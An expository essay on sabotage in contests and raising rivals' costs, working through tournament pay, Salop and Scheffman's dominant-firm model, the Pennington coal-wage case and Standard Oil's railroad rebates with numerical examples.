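# Sabotage and raising rivals' costs in economic contests, and what they predict for AI agents paid on relative performance

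## How harming a rival can pay

In economics, sabotage means costly action that worsens a rival's result in order to gain from it. Economists have studied such harm in two separate literatures. Labour economists asked what happens when a firm pays or promotes people according to how they compare with their colleagues. Specialists in antitrust, the law against abuses of market power, asked why a firm might spend money to make production dearer for its competitors so that it can charge more or sell more, a strategy they call raising rivals' costs. Both questions now arise for language-model agents, AI systems built on a language model that take a series of actions with tools towards a goal, because developers score such agents against one another and set them to trade in the same market. (AI safety researchers also speak of sabotage when an AI system undermines its overseers, a different subject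 and not the sense of the word here.)

### Contests, tournaments and pay

In a contest, competitors try to win a prize by spending resources they cannot recover. *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), includes sport, lobbying, patent races and war among its examples. A tournament is a contest in which prizes depend on the rank order of results, not the margin of victory, as when employees compete for a promotion. The prize gap is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive.

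Grading on a curve is a tournament many people have been through. *Students might be in competition with other students for their grades*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Eberly Center, describes a course in which the top 15 per cent get an A. A class of 100 therefore gets 15 As, however well everyone writes. The student in sixteenth place can move up through effort, which means giving up something, such as a weekend to study, to improve one's own result, or by pulling down someone in the top fifteen. In *Curve grading needs to go* (2016), the editors of The Tufts Daily, a student newspaper, retold stories of students who tear pages out of classmates' textbooks or hand them wrong notes, but doubted that the stories are true. The stories aren't evidence of how often students do such things, but they make sense only under a curve. If 90 points earned an A for anyone who reached them, a student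 would gain nothing by ruining a classmate's textbook.

Relative performance pay is any reward that rises with one's own result and falls with the results of others. It need not use ranks. For example, Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, examine a formula that pays a worker a fixed sum plus a set amount for each unit the worker produces beyond a colleague's output. An absolute reward is calculated only from one's own result. Commissions and bonuses for reaching a fixed target are absolute rewards, and so is a firm's profit, even though competitors can greatly affect it.

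### Two routes to a gain

A competitor can gain by harming a rival when its reward depends partly on the rival's result. It can also gain when its reward depends only on its own result, if the two compete in the same market, because a weaker rival may leave it more customers or let it charge a higher price.

Two sellers each sell 50 units. One of them can do nothing, or spend 10 on effort that adds 10 units to their own sales, or spend 10 on sabotage that takes 10 units off the other's sales. After that cost, the seller's income is:

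| How the sellers earn | Do nothing | Effort | Sabotage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commission of 2 per unit, in separate towns | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| 100 plus 2 for each unit of lead over the other, in separate towns | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Commission of 2 per unit, with the same customers | 100 | 110 | 110 |

When sellers earn a commission and work in separate towns, a seller who sabotages the other loses 10. Under relative pay, sabotage is profitable even though the towns are still separate, because it cuts the rival's sales to 40 units and the resulting lead of 10 units earns the seller 20. Reducing the rival's sales by one unit raises the seller's pay as much as selling one more unit. For the employer, however, effort raises the sellers' combined sales from 100 units to 110, while sabotage cuts them to 90. If both sellers choose sabotage, neither gains a lead, and each sells 40 units and is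 paid 100 after spending 10 on sabotage.

A tournament creates the same motive because harming a rival raises a seller's chance of winning. If the winner gets 120 and the loser 80, raising that chance from 50 to 75 per cent is worth a quarter of the 40 gap, or 10, before the cost of the act. The gain is the same whether the act improves the seller's own result or worsens the rival's.

When sellers share customers, sabotage can pay even though the formula for a seller's income doesn't include the rival's results. If the rival can no longer serve 10 customers and they all switch to the first seller, that seller sells 60 units at 2 each and, after spending 10 on sabotage, earns 110. If only five switched, the seller would break even. Sabotage can also pay by raising prices. If the rival's costs go up and the rival charges more, so that the first seller can earn 2.40 on each of the usual 50 units,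 the first seller's income after the cost of sabotage is again 110. An employer who replaced relative pay with a commission would remove the motive for harm between sellers in separate towns, but not between sellers who share customers.

John H. Patterson, the owner of the National Cash Register Company, used this market route in the 1890s. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, he employed salesmen who followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talked customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed. Patterson's salesmen did not have to promote the company's own machines, but the cancellations left customers free to buy from him later.

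*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) makes the general argument by contrasting raising a rival's costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitor gives up and then tries to recover the money. That firm takes a certain loss now for an uncertain profit later, and a large firm loses money faster than its small victim. A rival with higher costs, however, cuts its output even if it stays in business, so the other firm can raise its price or its market share at once. Raising a rival's costs may also require little spending, as with a compulsory product standard that shuts competitors out and costs the firm behind it almost nothing. The paper's model of a dominant firm among many small ones shows when the strategy is profitable even though it also raises the dominant firm's own costs.

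Whether sabotage pays in the example depends on its cost, which was set at 10. Chowdhury and Gürtler include in that cost the work of doing the damage and hiding it, and the punishment if it is detected. In both cases where sabotage pays, the gain before costs is 20, so sabotage would no longer pay if its expected cost exceeded 20.

### Cheating, punishment and spite

Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage from similar behaviour by requiring a victim and a motive of gain. An athlete who takes a banned drug is cheating but not committing sabotage, because the drug improves the athlete's own result without physically affecting opponents. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) describes sabotage as typically illegal and hidden, but gives negative campaign advertising as a legal exception. Some acts are both cheating and sabotage. In a heavyweight title fight against Muhammad Ali, Sonny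 Liston allegedly wore gloves with a banned substance on them that irritated Ali's eyes. This would have been cheating because it broke the rules of boxing, and sabotage because it harmed his opponent.

People who punish often expect no material benefit and act because somebody has broken a norm or treated others unfairly. Punishment is harder to distinguish from sabotage when the punisher is strong enough to bend the norm. Burma's military rulers detained Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party had won the 1990 election, and presented this as punishment, but Chowdhury and Gürtler class it as sabotage of a political competitor.

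Spite is harm for its own sake. Experimenters have found it in money-burning games, where people destroy other players' earnings although they gain nothing by it. Someone who sees only the damage cannot tell spite from sabotage. Removing the prize would help distinguish them, since people who harm others for gain should then stop, while spiteful people may continue. For the same reason, a count of harmful acts under relative pay is hard to interpret without a count for the same people under an absolute reward.

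### Why anyone pays on relative performance

If comparing workers invites harm, employers need a good reason to do it. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, gave two. The first is that rank can be cheaper to observe than output, in which case a tournament gives similar incentives for less money. A firm can count what a salesperson sells, but it would struggle to measure what each of five vice-presidents adds to company profits. It may still be able to tell which of them did best. O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1984), in *Economic Contests*, add that judges who want only the best essay need not read the weak ones carefully, and that some prizes, such as the job of chief executive, cannot be divided.

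The second reason is luck. Suppose a worker's measured output is the sum of three parts:

output = effort + shared luck + own luck

Shared luck is whatever affects every competitor alike, such as a recession, a hard exam or a supervisor who marks everybody down. When the firm subtracts one worker's output from another's, the shared luck cancels and only the two workers' own luck remains. Let S be the variance of shared luck (a measure of how widely it swings) and V the variance of each worker's own luck. A worker on a piece rate, a fixed payment per unit of output, is exposed to a variance of S + V, while a worker paid on the comparison is exposed to 2V. If S is 9 and V is 1, comparison cuts the variance from 10 to 2. If S is zero, comparison doubles it, because each worker is also exposed to a colleague's luck. Nalebuff and Stiglitz prove that when competitors share no luck, the best scheme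 pays each worker only on their own output. They also show that a firm with many workers can compare each one with the average, in which individual luck cancels out. This also weakens the motive for sabotage, at least when pay depends on the difference between a worker's output and the average, because cutting one colleague's output by 10 units lowers the average of 100 colleagues by only a tenth of a unit.

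When pay depends on comparison, the standard also adjusts to the difficulty of the task. Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out that a teacher who sets the pass mark in advance must guess how hard the test will be, but one who grades by percentile can use the same scale for every test and class. Experiments support the argument about luck. According to IZA World of Labor's *The pros and cons of workplace tournaments*, a research overview for managers, participants in laboratory studies put in more effort under tournaments than under piece rates or fixed wages when the same shocks hit everyone.

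Relative pay filters out shared luck because each worker's pay depends on rivals' results as well as their own. That same dependence lets a worker gain by sabotaging a rival. The firm cannot tell from the results alone whether a worker fell behind because of idleness, bad luck or a colleague's interference.

### Origins of the two literatures

Lazear and Rosen wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day they become president, even though their skill does not. They argued that the president's salary is a prize, which the company pays largely to motivate everyone still hoping to win it. They proved that, for workers who do not mind risk, a tournament with the right gap between prizes produces the same efficient effort as a piece rate. Their model excludes sabotage, because each worker commits to a level of effort before learning who the opponent will be, and so has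 no particular rival to harm.

Others soon noticed that the model left out sabotage. In 1983 Nalebuff and Stiglitz remarked in their closing pages that competitive pay rewards destructive activity "if it can hurt one's rival more than oneself", but they did not develop the point. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit two later papers with bringing such behaviour into the economics of contests: Dye's *The Trouble with Tournaments* (1984) and Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). The four criticisms in Dye's abstract concern other faults, such as the risk that workers agree to slack off together. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* became the standard reference. In it, Lazear defined sabotage as costly action by one worker that reduces another's output, and argued that a firm that rewards people by comparison can gain from narrowing its pay differences, because smaller prizes give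 workers less reason to be uncooperative.

The work on firms grew out of antitrust cases. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman and Higgins recount how Scheffman, then a staff economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, had to find a theory to support a case against the largest oil companies. The companies allegedly bought too much crude oil, which pushed up the wholesale price of petrol, while squeezing the margins of independent sellers. But the independents were in fact growing, largely because the big companies were selling them more. Scheffman kept working on the theory and published it with Salop in 1983.

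Critics have objected that the idea was older. Scheffman and Higgins list forerunners from 1956, 1957 and 1968, but reply that none of these set out the model, and that a result that looks obvious in retrospect took months to derive. Scheffman is defending his own work, but Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, agree that Salop and Scheffman produced the first formal model and treat the 1968 paper, by Oliver Williamson, as an early example. Majure and Sfekas (2025), in *Is There a Better Approach to Vertical Merger Analysis?*, describe such models as standard tools for assessing mergers between a firm and its supplier or customer.

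The models of sabotage and of raising rivals' costs overlap mathematically. Amegashie notes that one can model sabotage in a contest as raising the opponent's cost per unit of effort, which is what Salop and Scheffman's firm does to its competitors. A worker who hides a colleague's tools and a firm that drives up a competitor's wage bill both raise the other side's cost of production, though the worker benefits by ranking higher and the firm by earning more from its customers.

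## Coal wages in the Pennington case and the theory of raising rivals' costs

About 9,400 mines in the United States produced soft coal in 1950. The largest companies were replacing miners with machines, while many small ones still needed far more labour for each ton. That year the large operators signed a national wage agreement with the United Mine Workers, the miners' union, which ended a period of severe disputes over pay. Small operators later alleged in court that the large companies had accepted high wages because paying the same wages would put small mines out of business.

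### The case in court

The trustees of the union's welfare fund sued James Pennington and the other owners of the Phillips Brothers Coal Company for about $55,000 in unpaid royalties due under the agreement. The owners counterclaimed under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, seeking $100,000 in damages for 1954 to the end of 1958, when the company closed.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) sets out the alleged bargain. The union and the large companies thought the industry produced too much coal, and they agreed to solve this by eliminating the smaller companies. The union gave up trying to control miners' working time, accepted rapid mechanisation although many members would lose their jobs, and helped pay for it. In return, wages would rise as machines made miners more productive, and the union would demand the same increases from every other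 operator, whether or not it had machines or could afford to pay.

The small operators also accused the large companies of refusing to lease coal land to non-union mines and later refusing to buy or sell those mines' coal. They alleged that the companies and the union persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned electricity producer. According to the operators, the companies and the union then urged the TVA to buy less on the spot market, where many purchases were exempt from that minimum, and four large companies cut their prices there to drive small sellers out. The union had large investments in two of the four.

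A jury awarded the small operators $90,000, which antitrust law automatically triples. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in June 1965 without deciding whether the conspiracy had existed. It reversed because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to find a conspiracy on the lobbying alone, and companies do not violate the Sherman Act by asking officials for rules that hurt competitors, whatever their purpose. The Court also held that a union may agree on wages with a group of employers and then, as its own policy, press every other employer for the same terms, even if it suspects that some cannot pay. But a union loses its exemption from antitrust law if it promises one group of employers that it will impose those wages on the others.

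The small operators lost the retrial in 1966. According to Midpage, a database of court decisions, they had failed to show a violation by the "clear proof" that the trial court required against a union. The Sixth Circuit upheld that judgment in *Lewis v. Pennington* (1968). But in *South-East Coal Company v. Consolidation Coal Company* (1970), where another small producer had made a similar claim, the same court upheld a verdict of $2,410,452, tripled to more than $7.2 million, against the union and one of the large coal companies. The court noted that South-East Coal had relied on different evidence, and it required clear proof only that the union had taken part in or approved its officers' acts. Economists' standard example of raising rivals' costs therefore comes from a case that the alleged victims eventually lost, although the jury in *South-East Coal* believed much the same story.

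### One wage, unequal costs

Oliver Williamson analysed the dispute in his 1968 paper, *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*. As Salop and Scheffman summarise it, his argument depends on mechanised mines using less labour per ton than small ones. If a large company's mechanised mine needs one hour of work to produce a ton and a small mine needs three, a wage increase of $4 an hour adds $4 to the cost of a ton at the mechanised mine and $12 at the small one. The small mines then cut output, and the price of coal goes up. If the price rises by more than $4 a ton, the large company gains from the wage increase.

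In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986, published 1987), Salop and Scheffman point out that Williamson assumed fixed proportions, so that a firm cannot use less labour per ton when wages rise. He also assumed that the union could hold the wage above its competitive level by rationing labour. Without that power, the large company would have to hire miners it did not need to raise the wage.

A wage agreement also hurts only the rivals it covers. Henderson (1976), in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining*, reports a 1967 government survey in which nearly all workers in underground mines with 50 or more employees belonged to the United Mine Workers, compared with only a third in mines with 10 to 49 employees. The survey came after the period at issue in the Pennington lawsuit, but its figures suggest why the other parts of the alleged plan mattered. A minimum wage for TVA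 suppliers would bind even non-union suppliers that had never signed the national agreement.

The wage pattern is weak evidence of a plot, because a union has its own reasons to want equal pay everywhere. Mines that pay less can undercut the mines that employ its members.

### The dominant firm and its fringe

Salop and Scheffman put the argument into a model with a dominant firm, which is large enough to set the price, and a fringe of small firms that take that price as given. Each small firm expands until its last unit costs as much to produce as it sells for, so the fringe supplies more when the price is higher. The dominant firm sells whatever buyers still want after the fringe has sold its output:

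dominant firm's sales = market demand − fringe supply

The firm's residual demand curve relates these sales to the price. The firm chooses the point on the curve that earns the most profit.

Suppose buyers want 120 − p tons of coal at a price of p dollars, and the fringe supplies p − 20 tons. That leaves 140 − 2p tons for the dominant firm, which can produce any amount at $20 a ton. Its profit is (p − 20)(140 − 2p), which is highest at a price of $45. At that price, the firm sells 50 tons and makes $25 on each, or $1,250, while the fringe sells 25 tons. At a price of $44 or $46, the firm would earn $1,248.

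Now the hourly wage rises by $4, which adds $12 a ton to the fringe's costs and $4 to the dominant firm's. The fringe then supplies only p − 32 tons at price p, and the dominant firm's residual demand becomes 152 − 2p.

| | Before the wage rise | After it, at the old output | After it, at the best output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Price ($) | 45 | 51 | 50 |
| Dominant firm's cost per ton ($) | 20 | 24 | 24 |
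| Dominant firm's sales (tons) | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| Dominant firm's profit ($) | 1,250 | 1,350 | 1,352 |
| Fringe's sales (tons) | 25 | 19 | 18 |

Salop and Scheffman's condition compares the first two columns. A cost-raising strategy is profitable if, at the dominant firm's old output, it raises the residual demand curve by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Here the firm can sell its old output of 50 tons for $6 more per ton, while its average cost rises by only $4. Its profit therefore rises by $2 per ton, or $100 in total. The firm earns another $2 in total by lowering the price from $51 to $50 and selling two more tons.

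The fringe's profit falls from $312.50 to $162. Buyers get 70 tons instead of 75 and pay $5 more per ton, a loss of $362.50 including the value of the missing coal. The miners gain most if the whole increase in costs goes into their wages. They then receive $424 more for the coal the mines still produce, which would give a union good reason to cooperate.

These gains and losses add up to a net gain of $13, provided that miners who lose their jobs find others at the old wage. The sum is positive because some production moves from small mines, whose last tons were expensive to dig, to the lower-cost dominant firm. If the extra cost were wasted on paperwork instead of going to miners, there would be a net loss of $411. Salop and Scheffman likewise find that total welfare can rise or fall when the dominant firm increases its output, but show that welfare must fall if the firm does not.

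### What determines the price rise

The price rise of $6 at the old output depends on how strongly buyers and small mines respond to prices. Let d be the number of tons by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by a dollar, and s the number of tons that the fringe adds when its price rises by a dollar relative to its costs. If the price rises by r after the fringe's costs rise by 12, buyers take d × r fewer tons and the fringe produces s × (12 − r) fewer. With the dominant firm's output unchanged, the two reductions must be equal, so

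r = 12 × s / (s + d)

In the example s and d are both 1, so the price rises by half of the fringe's extra cost. If buyers needed the same amount of coal at any price, d would be zero and the price would rise by the full $12. If they could switch to oil at no extra cost as soon as coal rose above $45, the price would not rise and the dominant firm would still have a higher wage bill. Demand for coal was fairly unresponsive to price. Henderson uses an estimate in which a 10 per cent higher price reduces sales by 6.6 per cent.

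The fringe must also be able to cut its output. Small mines that dig the same amount at any price above their costs lose money when wages go up, but they leave the dominant firm no extra customers unless they close. *Cost-Raising Strategies* lists an unresponsive fringe among the conditions that favour the strategy because, if small firms withdraw a given number of tons, the price rises further when the remaining firms cannot replace them. For a given increase in cost, however, an unresponsive fringe withdraws fewer tons.

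The condition can also include the dominant firm's market share, m. Economists measure responsiveness by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for each 1 per cent change in price. With E for the elasticity of demand, without its minus sign, and F for that of fringe supply, the strategy pays if

fringe's cost increase / dominant firm's cost increase > 1 + E / ((1 − m) × F)

At the starting price in the example, E is 0.6, F is 1.8 and m is two-thirds. The right-hand side is therefore 2, so the fringe's costs must rise by more than twice as much as the dominant firm's. They rise by three times as much. A dominant firm with 90 per cent of the market and the same elasticities would need a ratio above 4.3, because raising the costs of a fringe that sells only a tenth of the coal does little to reduce the total supply. A smaller share lowers the required ratio, but the firm then earns its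 wider margin on fewer tons. Salop and Scheffman show that even a firm too small to influence the price through its own output can benefit if it has some way to raise its rivals' costs.

### Why a rival would believe the threat

The same coal market shows why raising rivals' costs is more credible than predatory pricing. To shut down all the small mines by undercutting them, the dominant firm would have to charge $20. It would sell 100 tons at cost and give up its entire profit of $1,250 for as long as the price war lasted. With the small mines gone, it could charge $70 and earn $2,500. But at $70 small mines would want to supply 50 tons, so the firm could recover its losses only if something stopped them from reopening. Their owners might also reasonably expect to outlast the price war.

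The wage increase, by contrast, immediately earns the dominant firm $102 more, so small operators cannot hope to outlast it. Salop and Scheffman add that a firm can often make a cost increase irreversible. A long contract or a new regulation is harder to undo than a price cut.

Predatory pricing can still be a credible threat. *Cost-Raising Strategies* cites work by other economists in which the victim cannot borrow enough to survive a price war, or the attacker gains a reputation that frightens later competitors. Salop and Scheffman suspected that firms seldom rely on low prices alone. Long-distance telephone companies accused AT&T of setting low prices and denying them equal access to its local network, and AT&T was found liable for denying access but not for its prices. The allegations in Pennington likewise combined high wages across the industry with price cuts on the TVA's spot market.

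### Buying up what rivals need

A firm can also raise the price of an input by buying more of it than it needs. Salop and Scheffman call this overbuying, and in their model it can be profitable even for a firm that has no use for the input.

Suppose that only 40 units of a raw material exist. Small firms need one unit for each product they make, while the dominant firm makes the same product without it, for $20 each. Buyers again want 120 − p products at a price of p dollars. The small firms also have other costs, which rise with output, so together they want to make one product for each dollar by which the product's price exceeds the material's price. If the dominant firm buys none of the material, the small firms use all 40 units and pay $10 for each. The product sells for $50, and the dominant firm sells 30 and makes a profit of $900.

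If the dominant firm buys 10 units of the material and leaves them in a warehouse, the material's price rises to $20 and the small firms can make only 30 products. The dominant firm now sells 40, still at $50, and earns $1,200 on them, or $1,000 after paying $200 for the unused material. Buyers pay no more than before, and cheaper production has replaced more expensive production, but a quarter of the material is wasted.

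A firm that makes part of its own supply has a further advantage, because it pays the higher market price only on the rest. If the dominant firm and the fringe both need one unit of an input for each product, and the dominant firm makes two-thirds of its units itself, a $12 rise in the input's price raises the cost per product by $12 for the fringe and $4 for the dominant firm. These increases are the same as in the coal example, although here both use the same technology. The dominant firm must still pay for any extra purchases needed to push the price up. Salop and Scheffman find that it may buy the input from outsiders for more than it would cost to make, because it loses less on each purchase than it gains from its rivals' higher costs.

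### Contracts, rules and lawsuits

Exclusive deals deny rivals a supplier or a customer instead of bidding up a price. The Lorain Journal, a newspaper, sold advertising space only to businesses that promised not to advertise on a competing radio station. In another American case, the retailer Broadway-Hale allegedly induced suppliers to refuse to sell to Klor's, a competing shop. Salop and Scheffman note that the boycott would have raised Klor's costs if it cut the shop off from the most efficient suppliers. They add that Broadway-Hale could have raised its own prices as a result only if Klor's was a significant competitor, since an attacker gains little from damaging a rival that few customers use.

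Regulation can also raise rivals' costs, and the ruling in Pennington left American firms free to lobby for it. Henderson studied federal mine safety laws as a possible example. The 1966 law reduced some injuries but closed many small mines, most of them non-union. The miners' union and large operators had lobbied for it, while small non-union operators had opposed it. The same groups took the same sides on the 1969 law, which raised the cost of coal significantly and, by Henderson's estimate, did not reduce deaths.

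Henderson weighs another explanation, in which angry miners forced these safety laws on their employers and on union leaders who had neglected the miners. In that case the large operators should have opposed the laws, but they supported them. Their support fits the theory of raising rivals' costs but doesn't prove their motive. Henderson was generally sceptical of the economic case for safety regulation, and a company that already ran safer mines could have favoured the laws without intending to harm its competitors.

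Many rules, such as those requiring forms or inspections, cost a firm about the same however much it produces. Hviid and Olczak study such fixed costs. Unlike a higher wage, a fixed cost doesn't change the cost of the next unit, so a rival that stays in the market has no reason to produce less, and the cost matters only if it makes the rival leave.

In a hypothetical market, a single seller would earn 900 before fixed costs, and two sellers would earn 400 each. With fixed costs of 100, each of the two makes a profit of 300. One of them lobbies for a rule that raises fixed costs to 400 for both, which would leave each with no profit. If the other then leaves, the survivor makes 500. The strategy would be profitable even if the rule raised the sponsor's fixed costs more than its rival's, as long as the sponsor's stayed below 600. Hviid and Olczak contrast this with costs that rise with output,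 where a firm typically loses if its own costs go up by as much as its rivals'. They also show that a less efficient firm can drive out a more efficient one if the difference in their costs is small.

The rule makes the market unprofitable for both firms if both remain, but it does not determine which should leave. Hviid and Olczak argue that the rival will infer that the sponsor plans to stay, because nobody would pay to raise fixed costs and then leave. A stubborn rival could still refuse to draw this conclusion. The wage strategy avoids this problem because the dominant coal company gains regardless of what the small operators believe about its plans.

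Lawsuits are another source of fixed costs. Even where the loser pays the winner's legal fees, a company seldom recovers the cost of the time its managers spend on the case, and a firm with many patents can threaten one competitor after another. Manufacturers also pay supermarkets lump sums for shelf space, which makes the remaining space more expensive for everyone else. Hviid and Olczak describe how, when Folgers entered the market of the coffee brand Maxwell House, Maxwell House ran advertisements that resembled Folgers' as closely as possible, hoping to confuse customers about which brand was which.

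### When the strategy fails or the fringe gains too

In the coal example, the dominant firm breaks even if the wage increase adds $6 a ton to its own costs. At $8, its profit drops to $1,152. If its costs rise by only $4 but the small mines' costs do not change, it earns even less, $1,058, and the small mines' output grows from 25 tons to 27. A large company that signed a generous wage agreement therefore depended on the union or the government to impose similar costs on small mines. Small firms can also respond, for example by buying machines or finding another supplier. Salop and Scheffman's model omits these responses, so it may overstate the gains.

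A dominant firm can profit from raising its rivals' costs even if prices don't rise. Suppose buyers want 11 − p units at a price of p dollars, the dominant firm produces at no cost, and small firms always sell one unit between them. The dominant firm charges $5 and earns $25. Now suppose the small firms' costs rise, so that they produce nothing unless the price exceeds $4.90 but quickly resume production above it. The dominant firm then does best to charge $4.90 and keep them idle. It earns $29.89, and buyers pay 10 cents less per unit than before. Salop and Scheffman say this can happen when higher costs make the small firms' output more responsive to price.

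Higher costs can also benefit the fringe of small firms. In a corrected version of an example in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, demand is the same and the dominant firm again has no costs. The small firms can at first supply any amount at $1 a unit, so the price cannot rise above $1. The dominant firm sells 10 units for $10, and the small firms sell nothing. The dominant firm then raises the small firms' costs so that each unit costs them more to produce than the last, and they supply only p − 1 units at price p. The dominant firm can now sell six units at $3 each and earn $18. The small firms sell two units and make a profit of $2, up from nothing. Salop and Scheffman call such effects more collusive than predatory, because buyers pay for the gains of both.

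*Rent Increasing Costs* (Langenfeld and Morris, 1990) extends the argument to an industry with no dominant firm. In its example, 76 identical firms each sell 50 units at $62 and just cover their costs. They then adopt a common rule that makes expansion more expensive, such as a limit on advertising. Each firm cuts its output to about 33 units, the price rises to $75, and each earns a profit of about $111. They all gain from raising their own costs because the price follows the cost of the last unit, which rises by more than average cost.

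The profit attracts new firms. If a professional association or licensing board can make newcomers follow the rule, firms enter until there are 104, each selling 24 units. The price is still $75, but the firms no longer make a profit. None of them can afford to repeal the rule, because prices would fall and many would have to close. If newcomers can ignore the rule, they enter with the old, lower costs and bring the price back to $62.

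## Standard Oil's freight rates and the dispute over raising rivals' costs

During the 1870s the Standard Oil Company, John D. Rockefeller's refining business in Ohio, increased its share of the American petroleum industry from about 4 per cent to 90 per cent (Lamoreaux 2019, *The Problem of Bigness*). Montague, an early historian of the company, put its control at 95 per cent in 1878. The Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, but scholars still disagree about how Standard gained its monopoly (Orbach and Sokol 2012, *Antitrust Energy*). One explanation is that the railroads charged other refiners more to carry their oil. If so, the theory of raising rivals' costs fits one of the best-known monopolies in history, and the evidence for it is not limited to an unproved conspiracy in coal.

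### A refiner that policed the railroads

Refining was an easy business to enter. Lamoreaux reports that a refinery much smaller than Standard's could produce just as cheaply, and that newcomers accounted for most of the industry's growth around 1870. Refiners tried to limit competition by agreement. When their pool collapsed in 1872, Rockefeller dismissed such arrangements as "ropes of sand".

A new railroad was much harder to start because it needed track. But the three main lines that carried oil east also struggled to keep agreements, since each could win traffic by secretly offering a discount. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that Standard solved this problem for the railroads by shifting its own shipments among them so that each kept its agreed share of traffic.

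Suppose three railroads agree to carry 40, 30 and 30 of the 100 carloads that refiners send east each day. The first railroad secretly cuts its rate to independent refiners and wins six carloads from the other two. Standard, which ships 60 carloads a day, then switches six of its own to the other lines. The first railroad is back to 40 carloads, some of them now at a discount, so it has lost money by cheating. A refiner shipping five carloads a day could not have offset the first railroad's gain. Standard therefore needed a large share of refining to police the railroads, and the railroads helped it get one by charging other refiners rates high enough to make them willing to sell to Standard and to keep new refiners out.

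Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, points out that this bargain was odd, because a shipper normally wants railroads to compete and a railroad normally wants more than one large customer. Each side accepted the other's power because it got something in return. Standard could charge a monopoly price for refined oil and push down the price it paid for crude, but Granitz and Klein found that its power over prices disappeared whenever the railroad cartel broke down. This is strong evidence for their account, because a company that owed its position to better refineries should have kept its advantage when freight rates fell.

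### Fifty cents a barrel

The most detailed figures come from a plan of 1871–72, under which the railroads would have favoured a group of large refiners organised as the South Improvement Company. In Crane's illustration, the listed freight rate was $2 a barrel. A favoured refiner would receive a rebate of 50 cents on each barrel it shipped and a "drawback" of another 50 cents on each barrel an independent refiner shipped.

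| Per barrel | Shipped by a favoured refiner | Shipped by an independent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shipper's net freight | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Railroad's net receipts | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Drawback to the favoured refiner | none | $0.50 |

The railroad would earn $1.50 on every barrel, whoever shipped it, because the independents' 50-cent surcharge would go entirely to their favoured competitor. If that refiner shipped 60 barrels and the independents shipped 40, it would collect $20 in drawbacks, reducing its average freight to about $1.17 a barrel. It would also have less reason to undercut the independents, because each barrel of business it took from them would cost it $1.50 in freight and 50 cents in lost drawback, or $2 in all.

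Even without the drawback, the plan could have helped Standard by raising its rivals' costs more than its own, just as the wage agreement in coal could help a mechanised mine. If competition between railroads would have kept freight at $1.20, the cartel's rates would have raised an independent refiner's costs by 80 cents and a favoured refiner's by only 30 cents.

The railroads abandoned the plan in March 1872, before it took effect, because oil producers fought it so fiercely. By then Rockefeller was buying up his competitors in Cleveland. According to the Supreme Court, Standard acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 or 40 refineries in 1871 and 1872. Many owners thought Standard paid too little. Lamoreaux, following Granitz and Klein, finds the sales hard to explain without the freight plan, since firms outside a cartel can normally do well by underselling it.

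Standard's lawyers later objected that the contract could not have driven anyone out because it never took effect, and that some of the purchases came before the railroads and refiners signed it on 18 January 1872. Crane replies that the parties had settled the terms by late 1871 and that rumours of the deal had spread. Rockefeller cited the rebates and drawbacks when urging competitors to sell. Competitors only had to believe that their costs were about to rise. Those who sold could not reopen their old businesses when the threat disappeared a few weeks later.

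Under a later contract, the New York Central Railroad was also to pay the company 18 cents for every barrel Standard's rivals shipped, plus 10 per cent of the freight charge. Standard described this as payment for the use of its warehouses. Crane accepts that explanation for part of the money, but notes that the 10 per cent payment rose with the length of the rail journey, which had nothing to do with how long a barrel stayed in a warehouse.

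The contract also based the 10 per cent on Standard's listed rate, regardless of what the independent had paid. If that rate was $2, the railroad owed Standard 38 cents a barrel. A railroad that secretly charged an independent $1.50 would still owe 38 cents, so Standard's share of the independent's freight payment would rise from 19 per cent to 25 per cent. The contract therefore discouraged the railroad from giving Standard's competitors a discount.

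### Whether Standard earned its discounts

Klein (2012), in *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, writes that hardly anyone now denies that cheap freight was crucial to Standard's rise. The dispute is about why Standard got it. Klein summarises the opposing view of Michael Reksulak and William Shughart, who argue that large shipments cost less to carry and that the railroads simply shared the savings with Standard.

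Large, regular oil shipments brought the railroad real savings. Executives of the Lake Shore Railroad claimed that a freight car normally took 30 days to travel from Cleveland to New York and back. With 60 carloads of oil a day, they could run trains carrying only oil and reduce the trip to ten days. They would then need 600 cars instead of 1,800, which would cut their investment from $900,000 to $300,000.

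The rebates seem large compared with what the railroad saved by owning fewer cars. If capital and wear cost it 10 per cent a year, it saved $60,000 annually. If each car held 60 barrels, that came to less than 5 cents a barrel, a tenth of the rebate in the South Improvement plan. Standard also saved the railroads money by loading the oil itself and accepting the risk of fire. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* adds that railroads were reluctant to buy tank cars, which had few other uses, so Rockefeller built them and leased them to the railroads. These services may have been worth more than the faster trains. Crane complains that nobody defending the rebates has tried to show that they were in proportion to the savings.

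Standard also did not have 60 carloads a day when it promised them to the Lake Shore. It had to include oil from other Cleveland refiners, so it could claim credit for organising the shipments but not for all of the volume. Granitz and Klein argue that if Standard's rates had merely reflected lower costs, Rockefeller would not have needed to stop the railroads from giving discounts to independents.

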